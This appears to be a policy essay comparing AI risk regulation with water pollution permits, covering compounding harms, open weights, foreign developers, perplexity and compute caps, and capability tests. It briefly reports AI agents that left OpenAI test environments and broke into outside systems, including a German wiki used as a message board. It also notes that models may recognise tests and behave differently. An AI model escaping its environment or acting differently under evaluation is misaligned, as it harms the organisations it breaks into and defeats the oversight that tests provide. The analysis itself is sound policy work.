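Harms from different AI systems may multiply rather than add. Suppose criminals make 100 successful attacks a year. Developer A's model doubles the number of attempts, and developer B's model doubles the chance that each attempt succeeds. Either model alone would raise the total to 200, but together they raise it to 400. Each model alone accounts for 100 of the 300 extra attacks, and the other 100 happen only because criminals can use both. The regulator could split these equally between the developers, but that would be a convention rather than a measurement, and A could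 reduce its share by persuading B to make its model less useful to criminals.

Toxic chemicals can also act together, but water regulators can measure their combined effect by testing the whole discharge on live animals. There is no equivalent test for a country's mixture of frauds, break-ins and privacy violations. Ziosi and colleagues find it unclear how to add such different risks together, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the total unacceptable.

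Harm from AI doesn't dilute either. A million honest emails do not make a fraudulent one less harmful to the person who receives it. Some harms fade with time, as when a software company fixes the flaw an attack relied on. But a stolen model can stay in use for years, and whoever has it can copy it at almost no cost. A daily limit on the original developer would not remove those copies, just as a limit on new mercury does not remove the mercury already in a lake bed.

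A watershed has a mapped boundary, but harm from AI can begin in one country and end in another. Besides the agents that broke into Hugging Face, others left OpenAI's test environments in the summer of 2026. According to Parrack, these others took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. A regulator that measured only harm to Americans would have missed the Australian break-ins, and Australia could not have issued a permit to OpenAI's American data centres.

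Reducing compute or the number of answers may not reduce harm proportionally, since customers whom a careful developer turns away may move to a careless one. AI can also help both attackers and defenders, so a cap might weaken both. Some researchers estimate AI risk with *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams of cause and effect. Jackson and colleagues note that these networks cannot directly represent feedback in which an attack changes the defence and the defence changes the next attack.

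A state can revise a river's allowable load after seeing the results. A regulator could likewise tighten a limit on unsafe AI answers if injuries didn't fall. This method wouldn't work for an existential catastrophe, because the only clear proof that the limit was too loose would be the catastrophe itself, and nobody would then be able to revise it.

### Sources without permits

In the example of unsafe answers, the regulator set aside 9,500 a day for sources it did not control. If that figure rose to 49,500, the permitted developers' share would be zero. A regulator reluctant to shut them down would be tempted to assume that the other sources would improve. States made the same assumption about farms, which then missed their targets.

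Regulators can at least find a farm, but they may not be able to find everyone who runs a downloaded AI model. Once a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the parameters that make it up, anyone can download the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The European Commission's code therefore excuses a developer from protecting a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. By the same reasoning, a limit on developers with permits does little to prevent a misuse that a downloadable model already makes easy.

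Governments have more control over their own companies' models than over foreign ones. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. It could not have cut Americans off in the same way from a foreign model already on their own computers.

Foreign developers matter most for catastrophic risk, which need not rise in proportion to compute. A small share of the world's compute can run a stolen model on a large scale. At half their peak speed, about 47,000 H100s could handle 2.5 billion short prompts a day with a model of half a trillion parameters. If risk did rise in proportion to compute, a cap on American companies alone would cover most of the load from the United States and China, because Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as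 China, or 90% of the two countries' total.

Parrack argues that the American lead would disappear if China stole model weights, copied algorithms or trained its own models on American ones. He thinks leading companies are unprepared to protect themselves against a foreign government. A capped American company could therefore give rise to an uncapped foreign source, a problem with no real parallel at a sewage plant.

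An American cap could be more effective than it looks. According to the AI Futures Project, slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with weaker models and algorithms to copy or steal. The cap would therefore reduce part of the foreign load too. The size of that reduction would depend on how much Chinese developers rely on American work, and their own research would continue.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks it would probably require an international agreement. He reads Amodei as more optimistic about what the United States could achieve alone. If Lifland is right, a total load set by the United States alone would be like a limit on one state's discharges into a river that the other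 states along it had not agreed to clean up.

### Surrogates, end results and water fleas

A regulator that can't measure the harm might cap a surrogate that is easier to measure. By the standards for water permits, compute would not yet qualify as a surrogate, because nobody can show that capping it would prevent the harm. Even Dean and Larsen do not expect their 15% cap to be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

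Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower number indicates a better model. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

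A fixed perplexity limit, unlike a fixed compute ceiling, would not loosen as algorithms improve, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. But the limit would not capture improvements from later training, and Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could also manipulate perplexity. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They support a perplexity limit but prefer other ways of slowing development.

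The AI Futures Project's risk ceiling has the opposite problem. It limits what people care about, but like the terms the Supreme Court struck down in San Francisco's permit, it sets a result without telling the company what to do. The ceiling is easier to defend in one way, because it covers the company's own risk and not the condition of the whole world. But an AI company would have only the disputed judgment of its assessors to rely on, whereas a plant can check its toxic units with a laboratory test. The San Francisco ruling interpreted the Clean Water Act, so Congress could still write such a ceiling into an AI law, but companies would still have difficulty knowing whether they had complied.

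Tests of a model's dangerous abilities are the closest AI equivalent of toxicity tests on water fleas. Both examine the whole product without needing to identify what makes it dangerous. The court that upheld the water flea tests had evidence that repeated tests gave similar results and that toxicity in the laboratory was linked to harm in streams. Jackson and colleagues report that many AI tests have reproducibility problems, and that they show whether an ability exists rather than how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Unlike waste water, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

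More realistic tests could narrow this gap. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has models attack simulated computer networks. Such a test could help a regulator decide whether to approve a release, but its results could not serve as a term in the load equation. A permit writer can multiply a plant's toxic units by its share of the river's flow, but there is no similar way to convert a model's score on simulated attacks into a number of real break-ins.

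### Matching the best developer

The three developers in the example had rates of 3, 2 and 10 unsafe answers per 100,000. A regulator could require every developer to match the lowest rate without calculating a total allowable load. EPA likewise sets technology-based limits without considering the condition of the river that receives the discharge.

| | Unsafe answers a day now | At 2 per 100,000 |
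|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Developer B | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Developer C | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 80,000 | 52,000 |

The total would fall by 35%. The regulator would need only the developers' rates and evidence that developer B's safeguards would work elsewhere. It would not need to know how many answers lead to an injury, how many unsafe answers downloadable models produce or how many injuries society should accept. If developer C's users were very different, the regulator could treat C separately, as EPA does with different kinds of factory.

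The limit would not guarantee any particular level of safety. The three developers would still exceed the 40,000 available in the load calculation, and their total could grow with their traffic. But a regulator could impose the limit while researchers tried to determine what the allowable total should be.

Some safeguards, such as isolating agents during tests or giving a new model to a few trusted users before the public, can't naturally be measured as a rate. A regulator could require these as operating practices. The European Commission's code already does this to some extent, as it calls for companies to adopt at least the "state of the art" in many cases. It lists safeguards such as filtering training data and monitoring users' questions and the model's answers, but sets no failure rates for them.

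EPA could compare many factories, but the chairs who led the drafting of the code expected its safety duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. If all of them had weak safeguards, even the best would be weak. The companies would also have a reason to hide cheap improvements, or to avoid looking for them, because those improvements might become compulsory for everyone. And safeguards change much faster than methods of removing mercury. The chairs suggested updating the code about every two years, with emergency changes in exceptional cases.

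A more serious difficulty is that AI may have no proven equivalent of wastewater treatment. EPA could require chlorine plants to remove mercury because some plants were already doing it and inspectors could measure the result. Ziosi and colleagues find very little evidence on how well AI safeguards work in practice, partly because many are new. For loss of control, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that companies typically describe research they hope to do instead of safeguards they can use.

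Lifland and his colleagues do not think developers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI do what people intend. Amodei is more confident, and has promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But even if he is right, a regulator cannot yet measure how well a successful method works, because no company has yet made superintelligent AI do what people intend.

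Requiring every developer to match the best one would probably prevent some harm from unsafe answers. For superintelligence, the same rule would hold every company to the most promising of several unproven methods, and a company that complied might seem safer than it was. Under the Clean Water Act, some new factories may have to discharge nothing where that is practicable. A factory can sometimes do this and still make its product, but if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, the equivalent rule would be not to build it.
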